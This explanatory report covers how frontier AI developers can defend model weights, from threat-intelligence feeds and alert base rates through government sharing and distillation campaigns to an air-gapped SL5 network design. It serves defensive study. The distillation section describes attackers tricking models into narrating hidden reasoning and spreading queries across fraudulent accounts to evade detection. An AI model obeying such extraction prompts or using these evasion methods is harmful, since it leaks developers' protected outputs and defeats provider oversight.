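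Fully automatic blocking is risky because feeds can include legitimate addresses. Li and colleagues found addresses belonging to very popular websites, including GitHub and Dropbox, in 21 of the 47 address feeds they studied. An AI developer that automatically blocked everything on such a feed could cut its programmers off from code they keep on GitHub.

If the intrusion is real, the investigation will probably turn up new indicators, such as a second server. The developer can send these back through the same channels after removing its own sensitive details, but many organisations don't share what they find. Vasan and colleagues cite a measurement in which 67% of security vendors analysed threats but only 17% shared intelligence.

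### What different feeds can see

Commercial, open and government feeds draw on different evidence. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed account of commercial feeds, based on data from two leading vendors and interviews with 14 professionals who used paid intelligence.

| Feed | What it can see | Cost | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Customers' networks and the vendor's own investigations, sometimes including criminal forums | About $100,000 to $650,000 a year for a leading vendor | Licences forbid passing the data to third parties, and vendors usually vet customers |
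| Open | Attacks on volunteers' systems and on decoy servers, plus published research | Free, apart from analysts' time | Few, but attackers can read it too |
| Government | Reports from victims and allied agencies, sometimes supported by secret intelligence | Usually free | Few for public advisories; agencies limit who may see sensitive warnings |

The staff needed to use a feed can cost more than the feed itself. One bank employee put the cost of a threat-intelligence team of six or seven people, including tools, at €1 million to €1.5 million a year, and the price of a single feed at €115,000 to €135,000. Feed prices are negotiable, and one customer got a vendor to cut its asking price to a tenth.

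The licence restrictions may prevent an AI developer from using the indicators it has bought to warn a data-centre operator or a smaller supplier. Their purpose is to keep the indicators from a state's hackers, who will stop using a server if they can see that it is on a list. Open feeds let them check for free.

Every provider also has blind spots. A team leader at an oil and gas company warned Bouwman and colleagues that a US vendor would never report on US spying, and a customer in Japan found the market too focused on America. An AI developer should ask a vendor whether its customers include other AI companies, chip makers or data-centre operators, because a vendor that mostly protects banks may see little of the attackers who want model weights.

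Government warnings can be authoritative but late. The US government's December 2025 advisory on BRICKSTORM came about 20 months after the intruders entered the network it described.

*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) examined which public sources had published something connected to 54 confirmed attacks on critical infrastructure. It also checked 12 controls, which were serious vulnerabilities or warnings with no publicly reported operational damage within 180 days. Public research by leading security vendors was connected to 42 of the attacks and four of the controls. Alerts from US-CERT, a government response team, were connected to only 15 of the attacks but none of the controls. The US National Vulnerability Database covered 11 attacks and 11 controls, so it is useful for deciding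 what to patch but of little use for predicting attacks.

When a warning came on or before the day of the attack, the median lead time was 24 days for vendor research and 32 days for US-CERT alerts. Vendor research and one other source together covered 92.6% of the attacks, including those for which the signal was published afterwards. The study can help a company choose between sources, but it can't show how many attacks come without any public warning, because the team only included an attack if there was at least one public signal by the day it happened.

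### Coverage and delay

Nobody has a complete list of malicious servers, so researchers can't directly measure how much a feed misses. Instead, they compare feeds with each other or with an independent record of one kind of attack.

Li and colleagues collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of file fingerprints every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. Of the addresses listed for scanning the internet for weaknesses, 73% appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for password-guessing attacks and over 97% for every other category, including servers that control malware. Data from 2016 showed a similar pattern.

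The independent record came from a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses. Normal users have no reason to contact these addresses, so a machine that tries many of them is probably scanning. In three months the telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scanning feeds together contained 1.7% of them. The feeds contained only around 10% of even the scanners that tried more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day. Scanners are among the noisiest attackers, and a hacker who quietly contacts one company would be much harder to detect.

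Low overlap between two feeds may mean only that they cover different threats. To account for this, Bouwman and colleagues compared what their two vendors published about the same 22 hacking groups from 2013 to 2018. On average, the overlap was 2.8% for internet addresses, 4.0% for domain names and 2.5% for file fingerprints. If each vendor saw most of what these groups did, the lists would overlap much more.

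Their figures also allow a rough estimate of coverage. Over several months of 2018, the first vendor listed 13% of the second's indicators, and the second listed 1.3% of the first's. If both sampled independently from the same pool of indicators, these percentages would estimate how much of the pool each vendor saw, and the two together would have seen about 14%. Vendors have different customers, so the samples probably weren't independent, which would make their true coverage higher. Still, buying a second expensive feed seems to reveal more of the pool but far from all of it.

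Feeds can add more when they focus on a new topic. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat found that when a volunteer community listed malicious domains, existing abuse-detection systems had already detected 58.4% of them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19.

Delays vary by type of indicator. Most of Li and colleagues' scanning feeds lagged the telescope by a median of one to three days. Jin and colleagues compared about six million STIX objects from ten open sources with VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files and links with many antivirus programs. The sources shared about 72% of malicious links no later than the day they appeared on VirusTotal, but they were much slower with malware fingerprints. Bouwman and colleagues found an average delay of over a month between their two paid vendors, but could calculate this from only 44 shared indicators.

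*TIBlender* (2026) describes a more recent system that collects indicators from social media. Of 1,126 items that the system and six public feeds all had a chance to report, the system reported 18.7% first. Watching social media therefore gains some time, but the feeds were at least as fast for about four in five items.

A delay matters more when the intrusion is short. An indicator that arrives the next day can't stop an AI-assisted intrusion that takes a few hours. It could still expose an intruder who stays for months, as BRICKSTORM's operators did, if the developer has kept logs that go back far enough.

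### What an attacker can cheaply change

The security analyst David Bianco ranked types of indicator by how hard they are for an attacker to change, and called the ranking the pyramid of pain.

File fingerprints are the easiest indicators for an attacker to change. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different code, so an attacker can get a new one by recompiling the program. Internet addresses are harder to change, since the attacker may have to rent another server and alter any malware that contains the old address. Domain names are slightly harder again, because the attacker has to find and register a new one that will look convincing to the victim.

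The next level up is artefacts on the network or on a computer, such as the intervals at which malware contacts its server. Some attack software lets its operator adjust these. Tools are harder to replace. The top level is tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning how the attacker works. To change these, a group like Warp Panda would have to learn another way of breaking in and spreading.

Feeds contain mostly details that attackers can easily change. Paine and colleagues report that in January 2023 the open community AlienVault held about 5.5 million file fingerprints and 65 million domain names, but only 631 entries for attacker groups and their methods. In Jin and colleagues' data, malware fingerprints and links made up more than 90% of the total, and only 0.09% of indicators included a rule that a security system could use to detect an attack.

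Detection rules written in the YARA language describe patterns inside malicious files, so one rule can catch several versions of the same malware. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) reports 8.4 million occurrences of such rules in 1,853 public repositories. The vast majority were duplicates, and new rules often took a long time to reach the repositories that copied them.

Behaviour is a less precise sign of an attack than a known malicious file, which is malicious wherever it turns up. Like attackers, administrators log in remotely, move between machines and compress large files.

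### Which behaviour an AI developer should log

ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. It groups behaviour by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting in, keeping access or taking data out, and lists the techniques attackers use to achieve each one. Altering a file's timestamp, as Warp Panda did, is a technique for avoiding detection.

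The catalogue gives analysts a common vocabulary, so they can compare reports of break-ins at a chip maker and a bank. A developer can also use it to find gaps in its monitoring, by listing the techniques of the groups most likely to attack it and checking which of its logs would show each one. Having a log that covers a technique doesn't guarantee detection, though, because there may be ten ways to carry out the technique and the company's detection rule may recognise only two.

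MITRE's ATLAS is a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems. It includes poisoning training data, copying a model by querying it repeatedly and using prompts to make a model misbehave. Its case studies include both real incidents and researchers' exercises. A developer worried about theft needs ATT&CK at least as much as ATLAS, because only five of the 38 ways RAND lists to steal model weights are specific to AI.

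Neither catalogue is useful without records of the relevant activity. Standard security products monitor office computers, email and network traffic, but they don't identify which files are model weights or which jobs belong on a training cluster, so an AI developer has to add its own logs.

| Source of logs | What to record | What might indicate an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | Every time an account or machine reads, copies or exports weights, including checkpoints (copies saved during training) | An account reads a complete model for the first time, or a copy appears on a machine that neither trains nor runs models |
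| Training clusters | Who starts each job, what code it runs, and changes to data or administrators' accounts | A job loads weights but isn't on anybody's schedule |
| Model access | Which employee, contractor or customer uses which model, and how much | A contractor's account is suddenly active from a new place, or many accounts send systematically varied questions, as in distillation |
| Package registries | Which machine downloaded which version of which outside software | A machine bypasses the company's approved copies, or installs a version published hours ago |

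The registry logs are probably the easiest to combine with a feed. When North Korean hackers compromised the Axios package, a company with these logs could search for the bad version and list the affected machines within minutes. Without the logs, it would have had to examine every machine.

Weight-storage logs are harder to interpret, because large transfers are normal there. Starting a model on hundreds of machines means copying its weights to all of them, so an alarm for any transfer over a terabyte would go off constantly. A better rule would check which account requested the copy and where it went.

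### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a developer's systems record 100 million events a day, of which 100 are hostile. The developer's detection rules catch 90% of the hostile events and raise one false alarm for every 100,000 harmless ones. The rules therefore produce 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so about 8% of the alerts are real.

The rules wrongly flag only 0.001% of harmless events, but harmless events outnumber hostile ones by a million to one, so there are about ten false alerts for every hostile event. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the 1,090 daily alerts require about 182 hours of work, or 23 analysts on eight-hour shifts.

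| Rules | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect 90%, one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Detect 100%, same false-alarm rate | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Detect 90%, one false alarm per million | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Detect 10%, one false alarm per 10 million | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Perfect detection barely raises the share of alerts that are real, while cutting false alarms by a factor of ten makes nearly half of them real. The rules in the last row miss 90 of 100 hostile events, but those events may all belong to one intrusion, and the developer only needs to notice one of them and investigate it properly. However, the misses may not be independent. An intruder who has learned how to avoid a rule can probably avoid it every time, so the developer needs several rules that detect different things.

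This arithmetic helps explain how customers choose feeds. The professionals Bouwman and colleagues interviewed preferred small, curated lists, mainly because these wasted less of their analysts' time. The head of one security team said that a paid source had negative value for him because most of its alarms were false. Hardly anyone worried about what the smaller lists left out. A bank that faces thousands of routine attacks may be right to accept that risk, but an AI developer could permanently lose control of its weights through one missed intrusion. It therefore has more reason to pay for extra analysts, at least to review alerts about the few machines that can reach the weights.

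### Attacks that leave no earlier trace

A state that badly wants one developer's weights can rent new servers, register new domains and write malware that it uses nowhere else. There are then no indicators to share before the operation starts, so even a feed with full coverage and no delay would contain nothing about it.

Many state operations aren't so carefully separated. Vapor Panda attacked its many targets through one controller, and even SweetSpecter's narrow campaign used malware that researchers had seen before. Feeds are therefore useful against the standard operations in RAND's OC4 class, but much less useful against an OC5 operation, for which a state has the resources to build everything new.

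Defenders can look for behaviour instead. An intruder with any set of tools still has to find the weights, gain control of an account or machine that can read them, and copy them somewhere. A rule that flags any new account reading a complete model doesn't depend on evidence from an earlier victim.

Analysts can also search without waiting for an alert, which is called threat hunting. They assume an intruder is already inside and look for what he would have left behind. To find hidden virtual machines like Warp Panda's, a hunter can compare the management software's list of virtual machines with those running on the physical servers and investigate any that are unlisted. This check would still work if the group replaced all its own servers and files, so a report on its methods can remain useful long after the indicators in it have expired. Four of the 14 professionals Bouwman and colleagues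 interviewed mentioned using threat intelligence for hunting.

Hunting depends on records that the intruder hasn't altered. Warp Panda clears logs, so the developer should immediately copy its logs to a separate system that its ordinary administrators can't change. It should keep the copies for well over 17 months. Otherwise, it may discover an intruder like BRICKSTORM's operators but be unable to find out how they got in or what they took.

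Behaviour is also a poor guide when the attacker is an insider whose job already requires almost everything he must do to steal the information. A researcher who works with a model's design every day doesn't look suspicious when he opens the documents that describe it. A good rule might catch him if he copies them to a personal account, as Linwei Ding did at Google, but if he reads them and remembers the important part, the logs will record nothing unusual.

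## Intelligence shared by governments and between AI companies

Threat-intelligence feeds contain traces that somebody has already found, usually on a victim's network. An intelligence agency can sometimes watch the attackers themselves, for example by intercepting their messages, and learn about an operation while they are still preparing it. A warning from the agency could help an AI developer even against a state that uses new servers and malware. Other AI companies can help too, because hackers interested in one frontier developer are probably interested in its rivals. But agencies have to protect their sources, and companies worry about breaking the law or helping a competitor.

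### Warnings from government agencies

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, so it can gather intelligence on state hackers that a private company couldn't legally collect. It passes some of this on through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, the centre shares threat intelligence with defence contractors, largely in unclassified form. In September 2023, the NSA announced an AI Security Center within the Collaboration Center to help protect American AI from foreign theft and tampering. In June 2026, CNAS was still urging the NSA to tell AI developers who was behind suspicious accounts, so developers may not yet have been getting the same help as defence contractors.

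CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, deals with a much wider range of companies. It publishes advisories, like the one on BRICKSTORM. It also took over Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that the Department of Homeland Security launched in 2016 for exchanging indicators in the STIX format. A developer can load these indicators into the same platform as its commercial feeds. CISA created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which company and government analysts plan responses together. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook on how AI companies could use the collaborative to share information about incidents and vulnerabilities.

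If FBI agents seize a server that hackers used and find a company's files on it, they can warn that company. This is far more useful to the victim than a general advisory, but it comes after the intruders have got in. Companies can also report attacks to the FBI. The American Hospital Association's notice *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) repeats the instructions from a joint advisory that August. Victims should contact the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center or a local field office and give the time and place of the incident, the type of activity, the equipment involved and a contact person.

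In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, combines several of these roles. It publishes advisories, often jointly with US agencies, and created Early Warning, a free service that checks threat information against the internet addresses and domain names an organisation has registered with it. The National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, advises companies on spies, insiders and physical security. The AI Security Institute mostly tests models, so a developer that suspected a break-in would go to the National Cyber Security Centre.

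### Bodies for sharing between companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In March 2025, the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. CNAS reported in June 2026 that members had begun sharing, but xAI, which makes the Grok models, hadn't joined. An attacker who moved from a member's service to xAI's could therefore escape the forum's notice.

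Many other industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, which collects warnings from members and government agencies and sends them to all members. These centres can work quickly. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) gave the water industry a summary of a federal advisory two days after it came out.

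The July 2025 US AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Eleven months later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) still described it as a proposal. CNAS wants it to become the main hub between government and industry, but thinks companies should run a separate forum for signals they need to exchange within minutes.

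### Secrecy and the Traffic Light Protocol

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a hacker names the employee at an AI company he plans to deceive. If the NSA tells the company, the company can warn the employee and reset her passwords. The hacker may then notice that his plan failed, guess that somebody is reading his messages and change how he communicates. The NSA would then lose a source of information about later attacks.

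Agencies can reduce this risk by removing details. The NSA could tell the company to expect phishing against its research staff, which would reveal less to the hacker but also give the company less to act on. Or agencies can share the secret version with people who have security clearances. CNAS notes that few AI companies have cleared staff or secure rooms for classified material, and suggests that the government sponsor clearances for a few security employees at each major developer and cloud company. Even then, a cleared analyst who knows that a server is compromised may have to persuade uncleared engineers to shut it down without telling them why.

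Unclassified warnings can also carry restrictions on sharing, which security teams mark using the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a convention maintained by an international association of incident responders.

| Marking | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual people to whom the source gives it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
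| TLP:AMBER | People who need it in the recipient's organisation or in organisations it provides with security services |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The markings are separate from government classification and have no legal force, but a company that ignores them may stop receiving warnings. The markings can also keep information from people who need it. If a developer receives a TLP:AMBER warning about a flaw in cooling equipment, it can't forward it to the company that runs its data centre without asking the source for permission, which takes time, because TLP:AMBER allows sharing with clients but not suppliers. The developer could forward a TLP:CLEAR warning without asking, but attackers can read those too.

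### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

In the United States, companies share threat information voluntarily, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces the legal risk of doing so. It protects companies from lawsuits for sharing threat indicators and defensive measures with each other or the government, provided they remove personal information unrelated to the threat. It also exempts this sharing from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already said in 2014 that properly designed sharing shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, since technical details about an attack don't reveal things like prices.

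Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) reports that the Act briefly expired during that year's government shutdown, and *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports two lapses in all. Congress has since extended the Act to 11 December 2026 through a stopgap spending law. A lapse doesn't make sharing illegal, but companies lose the Act's protection for anything they share during it.

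A longer renewal has support but keeps stalling in Congress. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the House of Representatives included an extension to 2035 in its annual defence bill, and 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep it there. The Senate hadn't begun debating its own version of the bill because a vote to start failed 50 to 46 in July over unrelated disputes about Iran and funding. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, also insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

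Another stopgap law could extend the Act. But as the December deadline approached, Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reported that the two chambers still hadn't agreed on total spending. An AI company's lawyers can't easily approve a permanent arrangement for sharing data with rivals when the legal protection might disappear within weeks.

### How distillation campaigns spread their requests

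Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, shows why AI companies need to share what they see. Distillers send the model questions as any customer might, but they send millions of them. They don't need to break into the developer's network or access the weights.

According to CNAS, a developer can have the stronger model write training examples, show its step-by-step reasoning, clean up training data or grade the answers of the model in training. Reasoning is especially valuable because it teaches the new model how to reach an answer. Many US companies hide it, so distillers try to trick the model into revealing it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* gives the example of asking a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has already given.

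Anthropic's regional restrictions bar Chinese AI labs from using Claude, but many of those that want it get access through transfer stations, which are businesses that resell unauthorised access to US models. A transfer station collects accounts, often under false identities, and forwards its customers' questions through servers in places such as Hong Kong and Singapore. CNAS found that the top reseller of Claude access had made more than 50,000 transactions. Another reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary business expenses, so it evidently expects to lose accounts.

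The transfer station mixes the distiller's questions with ordinary requests for translation or code and spreads them across many accounts. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

Requests can also reach the same model through different companies. A customer can use Claude through Anthropic or through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon promises its customers not to share their questions or the answers with the model's developer. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which CNAS calls token mixers, let programmers use many companies' models through one connection. They are legitimate businesses, but the company running the model can't tell which OpenRouter user sent a request.

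| Company | What it can see | What it can't see or doesn't share |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Questions, accounts, network addresses and usage patterns on its own service | Most use of its model through cloud companies |
| Cloud company | The same details for models it runs | Use on other services; privacy promises may stop it from sharing its own data |
| Commercial token mixer | Which customer sent each request, and to which model | It has no duty to share this, and earns money from each request |
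| Transfer station | Sometimes the questions and the real customer, sometimes very little | It makes its money by hiding its customers |

Distillers can also run free routing software on their own machines, leaving no outside company with a record linking the requests. The model's operator still receives the questions and can recognise suspicious ones without knowing who sent them, but it sees only those sent to it.

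### Counting the campaigns

US companies and agencies published several counts in 2026. They measure different things, so adding them together would make no sense.

| Source | Who it accuses | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| Google, February | Nobody by name | Over 100,000 prompts in one campaign to extract reasoning |
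| NSA, CISA and FBI, 8 September | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since late 2024 |
| Anthropic, September | Seven Chinese labs | 151 million exchanges in a campaign it attributes to Alibaba |
| OpenAI, 30 September | People linked to Moonshot AI, for a core group of accounts | Related activity by more than 15,000 users |

The February figures, from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), average about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily have that many, so a rule that flagged only heavy users might miss most of the accounts. Anthropic could see the campaigns because it was able to link the accounts. Another company that saw only 50 of them might have found nothing unusual.

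The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much the labs gained. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It says that even a third of that would be larger "by orders of magnitude" than the 6.4 billion tokens in one part of the training data for DeepSeek's R1 model. A third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or roughly 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The labs' shares were also unequal, with MiniMax accounting for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek and Moonshot together for about three million.

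Anthropic's September report described a much larger campaign and additional methods. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the report. The Alibaba campaign targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and involved more than nine times as many exchanges as the three campaigns in February's count combined. Some labs also secretly sent their own customers' requests to Claude, or bought records of other people's conversations with it. Sharing account data would do little to stop the purchases, because the people who had those conversations may have been genuine customers. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) calls this route "elusive".

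Anthropic says that its new defences cut the amount of data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. But the company can only measure campaigns it detects, so part of the fall could come from distillers who learned to hide better. Others may have switched to other companies' models. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, unnamed sources told The Information that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed Chinese labs towards OpenAI. Nobody has published logs that would confirm this. If it is true, OpenAI would have benefited from knowing which accounts and addresses Anthropic had just banned.

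### What the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint TLP:CLEAR advisory about Chinese developers that distil American models on a large scale. They named six companies, listed many of the US models each had allegedly used, and recommended that US AI companies detect suspicious use, alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with each other.

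To detect distillation, the agencies suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs, including around-the-clock use and groups of accounts that behave alike. A legitimate company's automated software may also run all night, so a provider needs to see several of these signs to be confident. Distillers can read the same list and program pauses into their requests.

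A provider can make its answers less useful for training by shortening the model's reasoning, reaching a correct answer by a different route, varying the style or quietly switching the account to a weaker model. It can also add controlled random noise to the output, a method called differential privacy, although this can make answers less accurate. The agencies advise against telling suspected distillers, who would then change accounts. But the agencies report that the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so a crude change might not fool them for long.

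Secretly altering answers also harms customers whom the provider wrongly suspects. Suppose 20,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to distillers. A detection system that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags one in a thousand other accounts would flag 18,000 distillers and nearly 10,000 ordinary customers. More than a third of the people receiving worse answers would have done nothing wrong, and they wouldn't know to complain. The agencies say that providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a provider must first recognise which accounts belong to them. It would be safer to alter answers only for accounts with strong evidence against them, and to have a person review the largest customers.

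The agencies also want model developers, cloud companies and routing services to share what they know. Suppose a distiller sends requests through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Each company might see only a few hundred unremarkable accounts. If they compared records, they might find that the accounts shared payment details, changed models on the same day and asked questions built from the same template. The NSA might then be able to tell them who operated the servers sending the requests. The companies and the NSA would have to work quickly, because distillers replace accounts within hours and adapt to new models almost as fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

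SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies didn't say who should organise this sharing or what legal protection companies would have. The 2015 Act may not cover this sharing, because distillers misuse a commercial service instead of using malware or breaking into a network. The House bill that would renew the Act adds a definition of AI, but that alone wouldn't make a list of suspicious customers a cyber threat indicator.

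The Stored Communications Act also restricts what providers can disclose about their customers' messages and records. Providers may make disclosures to protect their own rights or property, but it is unclear whether this exception would let Anthropic send customer records to OpenAI so that OpenAI can protect itself. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to state that companies may share account details, network addresses and usage patterns, but not the content of conversations.

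Companies could compare questions without revealing them by exchanging hashes, as technology companies already do to find copies of terrorist material. Two providers that received the same question would compute the same hash. But distillers can vary their wording automatically, and ordinary hashes of the reworded questions wouldn't match. The companies would need to hash only the fixed part of a template, or use a looser fingerprint that gives similar results for similar questions. Looser matching would produce more false matches between innocent customers.

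### Disputes over the accusations

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it. US companies have also distilled each other's models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court to using output from OpenAI's models to train xAI's. The agencies' list for Moonshot even includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and adapt.

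The stronger complaint is about how the Chinese companies got access. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* points out, but using false identities or stolen payment details may be fraud. Using a model's output to build a competitor can also breach the provider's terms of service, but that is a dispute between businesses unless fraud is involved. In either case, the provider has good grounds to ban the accounts. Whether a government should impose sanctions is harder to decide and depends partly on what the Chinese state did.

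The agencies say only that the campaigns happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them, and SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that it did. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but this doesn't mean officials knew about fraudulent accounts. CNAS adds that some transfer stations send traffic over the networks of state-linked telecoms companies, which Chinese law requires to cooperate with the security services. The state could therefore read some of the conversations, regardless of who ordered the campaigns. On the public evidence, the campaigns look more like aggressive copying by companies than operations by an intelligence service.

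Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse, would benefit from restrictions on them, and haven't published the logs behind their claims. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that US developers themselves face lawsuits from authors and artists who say their work was used for training without permission. The lawsuits may make the developers' complaints hypocritical, but they don't show that the complaints are false. Several companies describe similar methods, and the agencies include details, such as how StepFun shared accounts among employees, that would be difficult to learn from one provider's records.

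Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent, however. They list US models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. R1 came out in January 2025, so neither model could have helped to train the original version. DeepSeek later released updated versions of V3, which might explain why the models are on the list, but the agencies' dates for the distillation would still be wrong. The mistake is a reason not to rely on individual entries without other evidence, though it doesn't refute the main accusation.

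The agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work is also hard to test. To measure its contribution, a researcher would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders have neither the data nor the original models. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Even if they are right, the omission doesn't show how much worse DeepSeek's models would have been without that data.

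China's government rejects the accusations. When the White House first made them in April 2026, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September, an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, although Moonshot had previously denied developing its models through distillation. Chinese officials were less dismissive in private talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

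## An air-gapped network for developing models

Shared intelligence can warn a developer of a coming attack, but an air gap removes many of the routes hackers could take into the network. The task force's March 2026 draft of the SL5 standard describes an air-gapped network on which a company could develop frontier models. The draft's rules would change researchers' daily work.

### Who wrote the standard

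According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, Lisa Thiergart and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, lead the task force. About 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators worked on its technical side. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former NSA cybersecurity director, among others, but note that these people don't necessarily endorse everything in the document.

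The standard is still at version 0.1, which the SL5 Task Force (2026) updated on 4 June. No company is known to have built the network it describes. In August 2026, the team was prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier AI companies, according to *Guy*, a profile of one of the standard's authors on the site of MATS, a research training programme. In *Security*, a talk given before the draft came out, Thiergart (2025) estimated informally that most frontier companies were somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3.

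The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and custom hardware. It adds these to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, so a company that met every requirement in the draft would still need most of the controls that existing high-security systems have. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. They expect such models to be more valuable for internal use than as a product. A company that depends on sales has less reason to accept the restrictions.

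### The outer network

The design puts one isolated network inside another. The outer one, called the SL5 network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Researchers use it to develop models and work with them internally. It contains the weight enclaves, which hold the weights of "covered models", the models the company has decided need SL5 protection.

The air gap closes the routes that most intrusions start with. If an employee opened an attachment like SweetSpecter's, the malware would run on an ordinary office computer with no path to the models. An attacker couldn't log in from abroad with a password stolen by phishing. Malware that reached the SL5 network some other way couldn't receive instructions from its operator over the internet.

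With an air gap, researchers lose internet access on the machines where they work, so they have to use another computer to look up an error message. They also can't install a software package with one command, because all outside data must first be screened in a separate staging area. If hackers have slipped malicious code into a popular package, as they did with Axios, this delay means somebody may discover it before the package gets through. But the screening also delays fixes for security flaws.

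Most experiments run in the outer network. Code that hasn't had a full human review can run there on confined machines with few privileges, which lets researchers try things quickly. Thiergart and colleagues expect the main use to be experiments that the AI models write and run themselves.

### Weight enclaves

A weight enclave contains every machine that needs to read a covered model's weights, and as little else as possible. These machines are used to train, run and fine-tune the model and to study its internal workings. The draft uses the term "air-gapped" loosely, since approved code enters the enclave from the outer network, and researchers on that network can send the model questions and receive its answers. A hardware limit on outgoing data is meant to make copying the weights impractically slow.

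Only signed code can run in an enclave. The company tests a program, then uses a secret key to compute a signature from it. The enclave's machines check the signature before they start the program. If an intruder has altered the program, the signature no longer matches and the program won't run. A backdoor like BRICKSTORM, disguised as a normal process, would have no valid signature.

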